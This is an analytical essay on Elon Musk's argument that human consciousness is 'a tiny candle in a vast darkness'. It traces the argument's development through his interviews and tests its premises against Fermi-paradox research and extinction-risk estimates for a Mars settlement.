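# Elon Musk's argument that human consciousness is "a tiny candle in a vast darkness"

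## What Musk said, and when

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, argues that humans may be the only conscious beings in the galaxy, so they must keep consciousness alive and carry it to other planets. He has made versions of this argument for more than a decade in interviews, talks and posts on the social network X. He gave a short version on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he spoke with Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock.

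Fink asked Musk what his ventures had in common. According to Rev's transcript of the session, *Musk Speaks at WEF*, Musk answered that they exist to improve the odds of a great future for civilisation and "to expand consciousness beyond earth". He said people should regard consciousness as "precarious and delicate" because we know of no life anywhere else. He joked that he was an alien, and said SpaceX had never had to steer any of its 9,000 satellites around an alien spaceship. He pictured consciousness as "a tiny candle in a vast darkness" that "could easily go out", and argued that settlements elsewhere would let it continue if a natural or man-made disaster struck Earth. "That's the purpose of SpaceX," he said. A second transcript, from The Singju Post, also includes the candle phrase, with only minor differences in the surrounding wording.

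In *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, Rogelberg (2026) describes this belief as the framework for all of Musk's technology ventures. The most relevant here are SpaceX and xAI. SpaceX builds rockets and satellites, and Musk wants its largest rocket, Starship, to make a self-sustaining city on Mars possible. xAI, the artificial intelligence company he started in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok and took "understand the universe" as its mission.

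### The argument in five steps

Musk usually makes the argument in conversation, and the pieces come out in a different order each time. Put in sequence, the candle argument runs like this:

1. We see no sign of anyone else.
2. So we should assume that we are alone.
3. Consciousness is then rare as well as fragile, and what is rare and fragile must be preserved.
4. A single planet can fail, so life must become multiplanetary: it must live on more than one planet, with each settlement able to survive the loss of the others.
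5. Consciousness should also expand, in the variety of minds and in their number, so that it can understand the universe.

Musk's argument starts from the lack of any sign of alien civilisations, known as the Fermi paradox. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory, "Where is everybody?" The absence is puzzling because the galaxy is so large and so old. On the best nights people can see about 2,500 stars, roughly one hundred-millionth of the galaxy's total according to Wait But Why's *The Fermi Paradox* (2014). Astronomy Cast's *Solutions to the Fermi Paradox* estimates that travellers moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way, which is 100,000 to 130,000 light years wide, in about a million years. Even if stops along the way made the spread a hundred times slower, it would take only about 2% of Earth's 4.5 billion years. One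 possible explanation is a Great Filter, some step or steps that stop nearly all lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads among the stars. The filter may lie in our past, in which case we are lucky survivors, or it may still be ahead of us.

Seeing nobody else doesn't prove that nobody is there, so assuming we are alone depends on a rule about where the burden of proof should lie. The natural defence of that rule is that one mistake is worse than the other. Wrongly believing we are alone would lead us to take more care of ourselves than we needed to, but if we wrongly believe we have company and then die out, consciousness may be gone from the galaxy for good. This defence holds as long as the extra care demands little of us, but at Davos Musk called for "everything possible". Rebecca Charbonneau, a historian at the American Institute of Physics whom Rogelberg quotes, had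 objected in *Scientific American* a year earlier that a "survivalist mindset" of this kind serves to justify "technological escalation at any cost".

At Davos, Musk also spoke of "life and consciousness" as if they were one thing, and his evidence was about a third, spaceships. Consciousness in the usual philosophical sense is subjective experience. A dog presumably has it and a bacterium presumably does not, though both are alive. A galaxy full of conscious animals that never invented radio would look as dark to us as an empty one, so the silence is evidence only about technological civilisations, if about anything.

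Unlike the rest of Musk's argument, the call to expand consciousness rests on curiosity, and it would hold even if conscious life were common in the galaxy. That makes it easy to miss in the short versions. At Davos, Musk explained it properly only near the end, when Fink asked about his inspirations. He described a "philosophy of curiosity" and said he wants to know how we got here and what questions we have not yet thought to ask, and that he expects AI to help.

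### From Mars to the candle, 2014 to 2023

Musk argued for settling Mars before he used the candle image. In an interview for *Aeon*, quoted in Gizmodo's *We Have a "Duty" to Explore Space, Says Elon Musk*, he spoke of "a strong humanitarian argument for making life multi-planetary", as a safeguard for humanity if something catastrophic happened. The blog The Frailest Thing (2014) was discussing the interview by 11 October of that year and considered its title, "Exodus", apt for both its subject and its religious themes. The humanitarian argument doesn't depend on whether aliens exist, because people would want to survive a catastrophe either way.

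Musk's argument had come to include the apparent absence of aliens by 2015, when he had lunch with Tim Urban, the writer of Wait But Why. Afflictor's *If We Are Very Rare, We Better Get To The Multi-Planet Situation* reproduces Urban's notes. Musk told him that the Fermi paradox "just doesn't make sense" and grows more worrying as time passes. He was not sure whether other intelligent life was absent or hidden, though he suspected a Great Filter. Afflictor's title is the start of a sentence of Musk's, which goes on to say that if civilisation is "tenuous", we must do whatever we can to improve our already weak probability of surviving. Urban's notes therefore contain most of the argument, but in conditional form and without the candle image. In August 2015, Wait But Why's *How (and Why) SpaceX Will Colonize Mars* set out to explain to a wide readership why Musk wanted a million people on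 Mars.

Lex Fridman, a computer scientist, has repeatedly interviewed Musk on his long-form podcast. Three of those interviews, episodes 49, 252 and 400, cover the same subject, but none of them includes the candle metaphor.

Episode 49 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Elon Musk*, from November 2019, includes a similar image of darkness, in Carl Sagan's words. Fridman had Musk read aloud Sagan's passage on the photograph of Earth as a pale blue dot, which calls the planet a lonely speck in the "great enveloping cosmic dark". Musk broke off to dispute Sagan's line that there is nowhere else to go. Before the reading, Musk made a point about timing that he has repeated ever since. He said that Earth is about four and a half billion years old, and that in another half billion or so the expanding sun will probably evaporate the oceans. If consciousness had taken 10% longer to evolve, he argued, it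 would never have evolved here. He wondered how many "dead one planet civilizations" there were in the cosmos, and guessed "probably a few".

That guess is hard to reconcile with the claim that we are rare. If the Great Filter is behind us, we are precious, but the silence is no sign that we are in danger. If the filter is ahead, the silence is a warning, but it also means that minds like ours arise fairly often and then die out. Musk draws on both readings. A defender can correctly say that either one favours a second planet, the first because it raises the value of what we might lose and the second because it raises the chance of losing it.

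In 2021, on episode 252 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk treated settling another planet as a Great Filter that humanity has to pass. He said that Earth will suffer some calamity given enough time, and that life could now leave the planet for the first time. He argued that this opportunity may or may not last long. For argument's sake, he assumed a 1% chance per century of an event that ends civilisation, a figure he credited to Stephen Hawking. At that rate, the chance of civilisation surviving 10,000 years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. He compared a second planet to an insurance policy.

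Musk gave his fullest account of why he cares in the same episode. Rarity alone does not make something worth preserving, as a rare disease shows, so the argument also needs a reason to think consciousness is good. Musk said "I love humanity", and that he would not care about any of this otherwise. Fridman mentioned Musk's talk of "preserving the light of human consciousness", so the image of a light was probably already associated with Musk by then, even if the candle was not.

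In episode 252, Musk also traced his call to expand consciousness to Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, from which he took the idea that the universe is the answer and the hard part is finding the right questions. To find them, he said, we need to expand "the scope and scale of consciousness", in which he included "silicon consciousness". The phrase covers both the variety of minds and the amount of consciousness. On the Full Send Podcast in 2022, he said, "More people, more thinking equals more consciousness" (quoted in Mollman, 2024, *Elon Musk says his religion is 'one of curiosity'*).

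In episode 400 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from November 2023, Musk made most of the candle argument while discussing aliens, though he didn't use the candle image. The podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* warns that it may have errors, and it renders the Fermi paradox as the "foam paradox" and great filters as "great vultures", but the reasoning is easy to follow. Musk had seen no evidence of aliens, which he found "kind of concerning", and he would have liked at least some archaeological trace. "We might just be the only consciousness, at least in the galaxy," he said. He dated civilisation from the first writing, about 5,000 years ago. That is roughly a millionth of Earth's age, so he called civilisation "a flash in the pan so far". He described how long life took to get from bacteria to many-celled organisms and then onto land, returned to the expanding sun, and said that if life stays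 on Earth, its annihilation is "a certainty".

Fridman offered a kinder explanation, that aliens have found us and are protecting us, as some governments protect uncontacted tribes in the Amazon. Musk said he hoped so. Fridman then compared humans to ants in the Amazon asking where everybody is, and Musk replied that ants "do run into a lot of other ants". That is a fair answer to the analogy, but it doesn't address the possibility that aliens are protecting us. Musk ended by saying that SpaceX had more satellites than everyone else combined and had never needed to dodge anything. This is weak evidence, since it rules out only aliens that stay in Earth orbit and get in the satellites' way. Ten minutes earlier, while explaining Grok, he had repeated his call to expand consciousness, this time specifying that he meant "digital and biological" minds.

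### The candle, 2023 to 2026

Musk used the image within weeks of that conversation, when he spoke in Rome on 16 December 2023 at an event organised by Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. *Musk reveals stance on aliens* (2023), a news report apparently from the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes him comparing humanity to "a tiny candle in a vast darkness", a phrase he later repeated at Davos. He thought humans were probably the only conscious species "in this part of the galaxy".

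The Rome speech contains the earliest dated use of the exact phrase found in a search that went back to the interviews of 2014 and 2015. An earlier use may well exist, because the search did not cover Musk's posts on X, his first interview with Fridman or any Fridman episode after 400. In a 2023 post on X, Musk called humans "the only tiny candle of consciousness in an abyss of darkness". He found an empty universe the most frightening answer to the Fermi paradox. Rogelberg quotes the post without giving the month, so it could be older than the Rome speech.

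Musk gave the argument its most categorical form in a January 2024 interview with the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro. He said the lack of evidence for aliens suggests that the "tiny candle of consciousness that constitutes humanity" is all there is. Mollman reports that he added that we should assume so "until we actually have firm evidence to the contrary". His earlier wording was more tentative: "if we are very rare" in 2015 and "might just be" in November 2023. He pointed to no new discovery in between, but he now treated humanity being alone as the default. He had also widened the claim, which in Rome had covered only one part of the galaxy.

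When Shapiro asked how a person escapes nihilism, Musk answered that his religion was "one of curiosity". He said that expanding consciousness requires more conscious beings and better technology, then a self-sustaining city on Mars, then expansion to the rest of the solar system and other stars, "and therefore, we need more humans". He proposed this as a new philosophy, then conceded that it was more niche than new.

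Musk returned to the link with birth rates on 6 May 2024 at an event with the financier Michael Milken, where he urged everyone in the audience to have at least three children. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's doomerist hobby is falling to sleep at night*, describes Musk's view of civilisation as a flickering candle surrounded by darkness, but the candle is in Hetzner's own words, not a quotation. Hetzner does quote Musk on the satellites, about 6,000 of them by then, and his warning that a civilisation confined to one planet is "simply waiting around" until it dies of "a self-inflicted wound or some natural disaster".

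At Davos, Musk made the same assumption and hedged it again. He said that we "need to assume" that life and consciousness are extremely rare, and that "it might only be us". Later in the session he allowed that aliens may exist, and that ships sent to other stars might meet them or find the remains of long-dead civilisations.

The image is much older than Musk's use of it. Sagan gave his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World* the subtitle *Science as a Candle in the Dark*, echoing *A Candle in the Dark*, Thomas Ady's 1656 book against witch-hunting. Both men used the candle to stand for reason in the darkness of superstition. Carl Jung came nearer to Musk's meaning when he wrote in his memoirs that the purpose of human existence is to kindle a light in the darkness of mere being. Musk doesn't credit any of them for the image in these interviews. In episode 49 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, either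 Musk or Fridman says he is a big fan of Sagan, but the transcript does not label the speakers. Musk does acknowledge a debt to Adams, but for the part of his argument about curiosity.

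## Are humans the only consciousness in the galaxy?

As evidence that we are alone, Musk says that he has seen no sign of aliens and that SpaceX's satellites have never had to avoid an alien spaceship. His best argument is that any long-lived civilisation could have reached every part of the galaxy by now, yet none seems to have come here.

Musk made that point most fully in a stage conversation included in the Elon Musk Podcast's *Elon Musk Discusses Aliens and Space* (2024). The host doesn't name the event, but it is almost certainly Musk's conversation with Michael Milken on 6 May 2024, because the episode came out four weeks later and Musk gives the same count of about 6,000 satellites. He argued that a civilisation lasting a million years could have colonised the whole galaxy at "a few percent of speed of light". Since nobody has, he thought civilisation was probably "precarious and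 rare". On this occasion he compared "human civilization" to a tiny candle, without mentioning consciousness.

Musk's figure of a million years is low, but close enough for his argument. At 3% of the speed of light, a journey of 100,000 light years takes about 3.3 million years (100,000 ÷ 0.03). *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) puts the age of the galaxy's thin disk at about 10 billion years, so the crossing takes roughly 0.03% of that time. A civilisation with a head start of 100 million years on ours could have crossed the galaxy about thirty times.

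Settlers could spread across the galaxy however slow their ships were, according to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019), which models travel between neighbouring stars. Stars drift past one another, so a settled star carries its inhabitants towards new stars even if their ships have a short range. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres per second, which is fast enough for this to happen within 300 million years.

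### How much silence proves

Let *p* be the probability we assign to being alone in the galaxy before we search, and let *q* be the probability that a search would find nothing even if others existed. If we are alone, a search will find nothing, so by Bayes' rule the probability that we are alone after finding nothing is *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If we start with a 50% chance that we are alone, and an inhabited galaxy would look empty 90% of the time, silence raises that chance to 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or 53%. If an inhabited galaxy would look empty only 10% of the time, silence raises it to 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or 91%. Silence is therefore strong evidence only if an inhabited galaxy would rarely look empty. The satellites' uneventful record is weak evidence because we would expect the same record in an inhabited galaxy.

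The lack of detected radio signals is also weak evidence that humans are alone, because so little of the search has been done. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) defined an eight-dimensional space for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), with dimensions including position, frequency, signal strength and how often a signal repeats. They added up the large radio surveys and found that astronomers had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this space. That is equivalent to checking 8,000 litres of the Earth's oceans, a volume between a large hot tub and a small swimming pool. The fraction depends heavily on the boundaries chosen for the space, and much of this one is empty interstellar space where nobody has a particular reason to expect a transmitter. Wright and colleagues note that coverage is many orders of magnitude better for steady signals from nearby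 stars.

*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, November 2026) estimates the chance that a signal from within 500 light years has reached Earth during the 65 years or so in which people have been able to detect one. In its model, planets pass at random through four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which a civilisation can send and receive signals. Across 100,000 random settings, with habitable planets around 60% of stars, the median chance was under 0.42. Among settings in which life takes about as long to reach the Space Age as it did on Earth, it was under 0.06. If 0.06 is taken as the chance of hearing from an inhabited galaxy, *q* is 0.94, and silence raises the probability that we are alone from 50% to less than 52%.

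The results vary widely around the medians. Many of the settings make contact either very unlikely or nearly certain, and Spahn and Teufl concede that their ranges are arbitrary. In one of their examples, a fifth of stars have habitable planets, civilisations transmit for 1,000 years on average, and the chance of contact by now is about 23%. With transmitters at that density, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain more than 10,000 of them at once, yet we would probably have heard nothing. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that civilisations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could overlap in time and never detect one another.

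The absence of alien settlers is harder to explain than the absence of signals, and Musk is right to rely on it. But Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that the galaxy, though it fills quickly, need not stay full. If a settlement lasts *T*ₛ years on average and can launch a successful ship every *T*ₗ years, the settled share of suitable systems levels off at *X* = 1 − *T*ₗ/*T*ₛ, and the chance that a given system goes unvisited for *t* years is e^(−*tX*/*T*ₗ). For example, if settlements lasted a million years and launched a successful ship every 800,000, a fifth of suitable systems would have settlers, and Earth would have a 78% chance of going unvisited for the last million years. Over ten million years, the chance falls to 8%.

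In one of their cases, where 3% of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, Earth has about a 10% chance of going unvisited for a million years. In a simulation where settlers survived only in isolated clusters, the chance was 89%. These are nearly the two values of *q* in the worked example, so the absence of settlers raises a 50% probability to 91% in the first case but only to 53% in the second. We might not be able to detect older visits, because a settlement that lasted 10,000 years four billion years ago would almost certainly have left no trace in the rocks.

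The weakness of this explanation is that it requires a fine balance. When suitable systems are scarce, each settlement must found about one new settlement on average. If the average is much higher, settlers fill the galaxy, and if it is lower, they die out.

Other explanations depend on what aliens want or can sustain. *The Sustainability Solution* proposes that exponential growth exhausts civilisations before they can fill the galaxy. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that species that reveal themselves tend to be wiped out, or that intelligent species keep quiet for fear of it. Such explanations have to hold for nearly every civilisation, because a single exception could settle the galaxy. If 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, we would still have to explain why we see no sign of the remaining 1%.

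### The odds before anyone looked

Even odds were only a convenient starting assumption. The galaxy's silence is surprising only if we expected to find other civilizations, and *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) attributes that expectation to intuition. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the expectation was a mistake.

People usually get it from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

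*N* = *R*\* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors: the rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, the fractions of those that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Most users put in one best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example that has nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for all of them gives a one-in-a-billion chance of intelligent life per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 cases, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time,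 because a few low draws can make the product very small, a possibility that single best guesses leave out.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses the Drake equation to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy, with a range of possible values for each factor instead of a single number. Astronomers know the first factors fairly well, but nobody knows how often chemistry turns into life, so the paper gives that rate a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of civilisations is 27 million and the median is 0.32. Before accounting for the fact that searches have found no one, the probability that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

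Finding nothing around 1,000 nearby stars raises the 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy to 53%. Finding that nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6%, which implies that an inhabited galaxy would look unsettled from here less than half a percent of the time. If that happened 10% of the time, as in the settlement model, the chance that we are alone would be about 92%. With the 89% figure, it would be about 55%.

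Sandberg and colleagues don't claim to have shown that life is rare, only that an empty galaxy is plausible enough that it should not surprise us. The 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement about our ignorance, and ignorance of how life began is no evidence that it began only once. That objection would defeat the stronger claim, but not the one they make. Their result is also fairly robust. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic estimate in the literature, the chance that we are alone only fell to 41%. When they resampled other researchers' published guesses instead of using their own ranges, it was 30%.

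### Hard steps and early arrivals

Some researchers instead argue from evolution that intelligent life is rare. In the "hard steps" model, intelligent life requires steps that *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes as "against the odds within the allowed time". Candidates include complex cells, photosynthesis and multicellular life. Under this model, time runs out on most planets before all the steps have happened.

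*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) builds on this model. If *n* hard steps are needed, the chance of completing them grows as the *n*th power of the time available. Hanson says in the *Robin Hanson* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that Earth's history suggests about six steps, so a planet with twice the time has 64 times the chance. Planets around long-lived stars should therefore produce most civilisations far in the future, and we look oddly early. The paper's explanation is that "grabby" aliens, who expand fast and visibly change whatever they occupy, will eventually leave no empty space for latecomers to evolve in. Grabby aliens must expand fast, because at 1% of the speed of light their territory would already appear in our sky as spheres larger than the full moon.

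Fitting this model to Earth's history and to our empty sky, Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Quiet civilisations would be rare too. We could expect even one other in our galaxy's history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 ever turned into a grabby one. This supports Musk's view of the galaxy but contradicts his view of the universe beyond it. If the civilisations that control nearly half the universe are conscious, a great deal of consciousness would remain after human extinction.

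In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may have been no hard steps. They argue that humans arrived late because Earth's surface had to change before complex life could live on it, with each change making the next development possible. Beings like us might then be the probable outcome on any planet that follows a similar course. That would undercut the grabby-aliens calculation, which assumes such steps, and one of the main reasons for thinking we are rare, but it would also make the absence of alien settlers more puzzling.

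On this evidence, Musk's premise is quite credible if he means that ours is the only technological civilisation in the galaxy. It could be slightly more likely than not or close to certain, depending mostly on how reliably settlers from other civilisations would have reached us, and the models differ on that.

### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, introduced the idea of the filter and asked how much of it we have already passed. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, argued that finding life on Mars would be bad news. Reason's *No ETs Is Good News for Humanity's Future?* summarises his argument that if life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life could not then be the filter, which would be more likely to lie ahead of us. Business Insider's *Here's Why A Leading Futurist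 Hopes We Don't Find Life On Mars* quotes Bostrom as saying that "dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit."

Musk, by contrast, told Fridman in 2023 that he would like to find an archaeological trace of aliens, and that there was "a good chance" of finding many long-dead civilisations that never left their home planets. By Bostrom's reasoning, such ruins would be far worse news than microbes, since they would show that life often gets as far as we have and then stops. Hanson (2021) argues in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* that the only reassuring discovery would be a civilisation that had survived and grown enormous.

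Ruins would also weaken the claim that we are alone, since they would make us one of many civilisations. If we are the first civilisation in the galaxy, the filter is probably behind us, and any reason to think our candle "could easily go out" has to come from nuclear weapons, asteroids and other dangers we can study directly.

Sandberg and colleagues think the filter is more likely behind us. In their model, silence cuts the estimated fraction of planets that develop life by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, depending on the kind of silence, but it at most halves the median lifetime of a civilisation. This is because silence most reduces the estimate for the factor we knew least about, which is the origin of life.

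*SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the filter is more likely ahead of us than behind us. It relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA), a disputed rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If a filter stops two of three planets, it could act before life begins, between simple life and civilisation, or after civilisation. One planet reaches our stage in the first two cases, and all three do in the last. If the cases start out equally likely, SIA makes the last three times as likely as either of the others, and with a realistic number of planets the ratio would be enormous. Anyone who accepts the rule has a reason to worry that the silence alone doesn't provide. But the argument also makes it likely that civilisations such as ours are common, so Musk can't use it to support the claim that we are alone.

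### Civilisation and consciousness

All this evidence concerns technological civilisation rather than consciousness, which is the subject of Musk's conclusion. The absence of technology wouldn't rule out even intelligent life, since crows are intelligent but don't build transmitters. Many animals are probably conscious, in which case humans are not the only consciousness even on Earth.

In Spahn and Teufl's main example, about 99% of habitable planets around Sun-like stars have "primitive life" halfway through the star's lifespan, but fewer than one in 100,000 have a Space Age civilisation. "Primitive life" here means any life that has not developed technology, from microbes to apes. Animals have existed for only about the last seventh of life's history on Earth, so most of those planets might have only microbes. Even so, planets with animals could outnumber planets with Space Age civilisations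 by thousands to one.

Musk's own views on consciousness make the premise harder to defend. In episode 400 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he wondered whether "everything's conscious or nothing's conscious", and about a minute later he said that we might be the only consciousness in the galaxy. Neither of the first two possibilities fits his argument, because humans would either be surrounded by other conscious things or have no consciousness to preserve.

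Musk held a similar view in November 2026, when he posted on X that consciousness is "either an illusion or ubiquitous on a gradient", as The News International's *What if silicon is conscious?* (2026) reports. He added that it was difficult to argue that carbon is conscious but silicon is not, which matters for whether AI could be humanity's heir. The first option resembles illusionism, a position associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, which holds that the brain represents itself as having an inner glow of experience that isn't there. An illusionist can still care about people, but has to explain their value without appealing to that glow. On the second option, consciousness is found everywhere in different degrees. Humans might then be the most conscious things in the galaxy, but they would not be the only conscious ones, so the candle would not be surrounded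 by darkness.

Musk may mean, more narrowly, that humans are the only minds able to ask about the universe, since he wants consciousness to expand so that it can work out what to ask. This reading sets animals aside and fits his philosophy of curiosity. It still doesn't quite match the evidence, because people asked about the universe for thousands of years before anyone built a radio telescope, and a galaxy of people like them would send no signals for us to detect. By Musk's dating, civilisation is about 5,000 years old, and we have been able to detect signals from other stars for little more than 1% of that time.

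A better repair is to say that humans may be the only minds able to leave their planet. The absence of settlers does bear on that claim, and the claim also gives humans a special role towards other conscious creatures. Whales and crows can't escape when the expanding sun boils the oceans, so Earth's consciousness can outlast the planet only if a technological species carries it away. Consciousness may be common even if the ability to rescue it is rare. Musk would have to give up the line about humans being the only consciousness, but he could keep most of his plans for preserving it.

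### "We need to assume"

Musk's "need to assume" works better as a rule of caution, to act as if we were alone, than as a statement of belief. That belief would go further than the evidence, which leaves a real chance that other civilisations exist and provides very little information about other minds.

But a cautious person can weigh the loss by its probability instead of assuming that we are alone. If the chance that we are alone is 53%, treating it as certain overstates the expected loss specific to being alone by a factor of less than two. That error is small compared with our uncertainty about whether any particular remedy would work. The assumption would badly distort the estimate only if we were very unlikely to be alone. At a 1% chance, it would overstate the same loss a hundredfold.

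Musk's rule is also incautious in one respect. If Kent is right to suspect that conspicuous species get wiped out, a careful species would avoid spreading visibly from star to star, and assuming that nobody is there would lead it to overlook the danger. The rule guards against one mistake but not this one, though nobody knows how likely hostile neighbours are.

Humanity's duty to survive doesn't depend on whether we are alone in the galaxy, as Musk's older, humanitarian case for Mars already implied. Being alone would add a further reason to survive, because our extinction would leave no one to study the galaxy. That reason might justify spending more on very unlikely disasters that would kill everyone, compared with likelier ones that would leave survivors. Detecting a signal from another civilization would weaken only this additional reason.

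## Would settling Mars keep consciousness alive?

Even if humanity should survive whether or not it is alone in the universe, Musk still has to show that a city on Mars would help. He claims that one disaster could end a civilisation confined to one planet, that a second settlement would survive whatever destroyed the first, that the chance to build it may not last, and that building it is worth the cost.

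### The case for a second planet

Musk sees Earth as a "single point of failure", the engineering term for a part whose failure stops the whole system. In episode 49 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a speaker who is almost certainly Musk says that civilisations used to rise and fall separately, but that civilisation now "rises and falls together" because geographic isolation has gone. A settlement on Mars would restore some of that isolation.

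On episode 400 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk gave the warming Sun and the extinction of the dinosaurs as reasons to leave Earth. The Sun will certainly end life on Earth, but that is no reason to hurry, since the half a billion years Musk allows is 100,000 times as long as civilisation has existed. He also asked where the dinosaurs are now and answered, "They didn't have spaceships." An asteroid like the one that killed them could come at any time, but such impacts are tens of millions of years apart or more.

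Musk's urgency comes from his claim that the window for leaving Earth may "be open now and then never open again". In episode 49 he added that the trip is only just physically possible, because if gravity were 10% stronger, travelling to Mars "wouldn't work really". The Moon landings give some support to his claim about the window. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has done so since, because governments stopped paying for it and not because of any catastrophe.

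Musk's dispute with Carl Sagan is also about timing, since both wanted humanity to settle other worlds. Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that humanity had no other world to move to, "at least in the near future". Musk replied in episode 49, "This is false. Mars." Someone, probably Fridman, then suggested that Sagan would have agreed but couldn't have imagined it at the time. But Sagan did imagine it. Sagan's next words are "Visit, yes. Settle, not yet", and later in the book he argues that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring". His statement about the near future still holds seven years after Musk's reply, as nobody has sent even an empty Starship to Mars.

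### How much protection it would buy

Suppose Earth and Mars each have a 10% chance per century of a catastrophe that kills everyone on the planet. If the two risks are independent, there is a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that both catastrophes happen in the same century.

Now suppose half of each planet's risk is common-cause risk, from dangers that would destroy both settlements together. A shared disaster then has a 5% chance of happening each century. The chance of two separate disasters in the same century adds about 0.3%, so the total chance of losing both planets is still about 5%. The last column below assumes survivors always resettle a lost planet before the next century begins.

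| | Chance of losing everyone in a century | Chance that humanity survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Earth alone | 10% | 35% |
| Two planets, independent risks | 1% | 90% |
| Two planets, half the risk common-cause | about 5% | 58% |

Even in the bottom row, a second planet is well worth having, but a third would hardly help because the shared 5% risk would remain. Halving the danger on Earth would help as much as settling Mars.

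Some disasters are more likely than others to strike both Earth and Mars. Mars would be safe from an asteroid that hit Earth. It would be fairly well protected from a pandemic, since the voyage of six months or more would serve as a long quarantine. A war or a hostile AI might spread there.

Toby Ord, who co-wrote "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", gave rough personal estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) of the chance that various dangers will destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century. He put the combined natural risk at about 1 in 10,000, nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, AI at 1 in 10 and the total at 1 in 6. If an AI catastrophe would reach Mars too, more than half of the total risk is common to both planets. Natural disasters, which supply Musk's most vivid examples, make up less than a thousandth of the total.

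### The argument in SpaceX's prospectus

Musk's argument became a statement of corporate purpose in 2026, when SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus filed on 1 June, describes the company's mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding "the true nature of the universe" and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". Under the heading "Why This Matters Now", the company argues that life on one planet exposes humanity to threats that are "unpredictable and uncontrollable on a planetary scale". It says that it does not want humans "to have the same fate as dinosaurs" and that moving beyond Earth will "ensure species-level redundancy".

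An asteroid is a poor example of an unpredictable and uncontrollable threat. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and in 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed the orbit of a small one by crashing into it. "Ensure" is also too strong if any of the risk comes from causes that could affect both planets.

SpaceX tied Musk's pay to the same goal. In January 2026 it awarded him 1 billion restricted shares. Condon (2026), in *'We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs'*, reports that the shares come in 15 portions of about 67 million each, and that the company's market value must reach $7.5 trillion before Musk receives them all. Each portion also requires "a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants". Ervine (2026), in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal*, notes that Musk must meet both conditions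 to receive any portion, has no deadline, and can vote the shares in the meantime. As Condon quotes it, the colony condition does not require self-sufficiency, so a city of a million people living on supplies from Earth could meet it without giving humanity a backup.

SpaceX's accounts show that AI is a higher priority than space for now. In 2025, its capital spending was $12.7 billion for AI and $3.8 billion for the space business. The AI figure includes xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. SpaceX also spent about $3 billion on research and development for Starship in 2025, when its revenue was $18.7 billion.

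### Starship, Mars and the Moon in late 2026

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight. It released 26 Starlink satellites, but an engine shut down early and SpaceX cut the mission short. On the next flight, on 13 November, the ship reached orbit again, but the booster missed its planned return to the launch tower and came down in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The ship returned after 22.5 hours and became the first to be caught by the tower's mechanical arms, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

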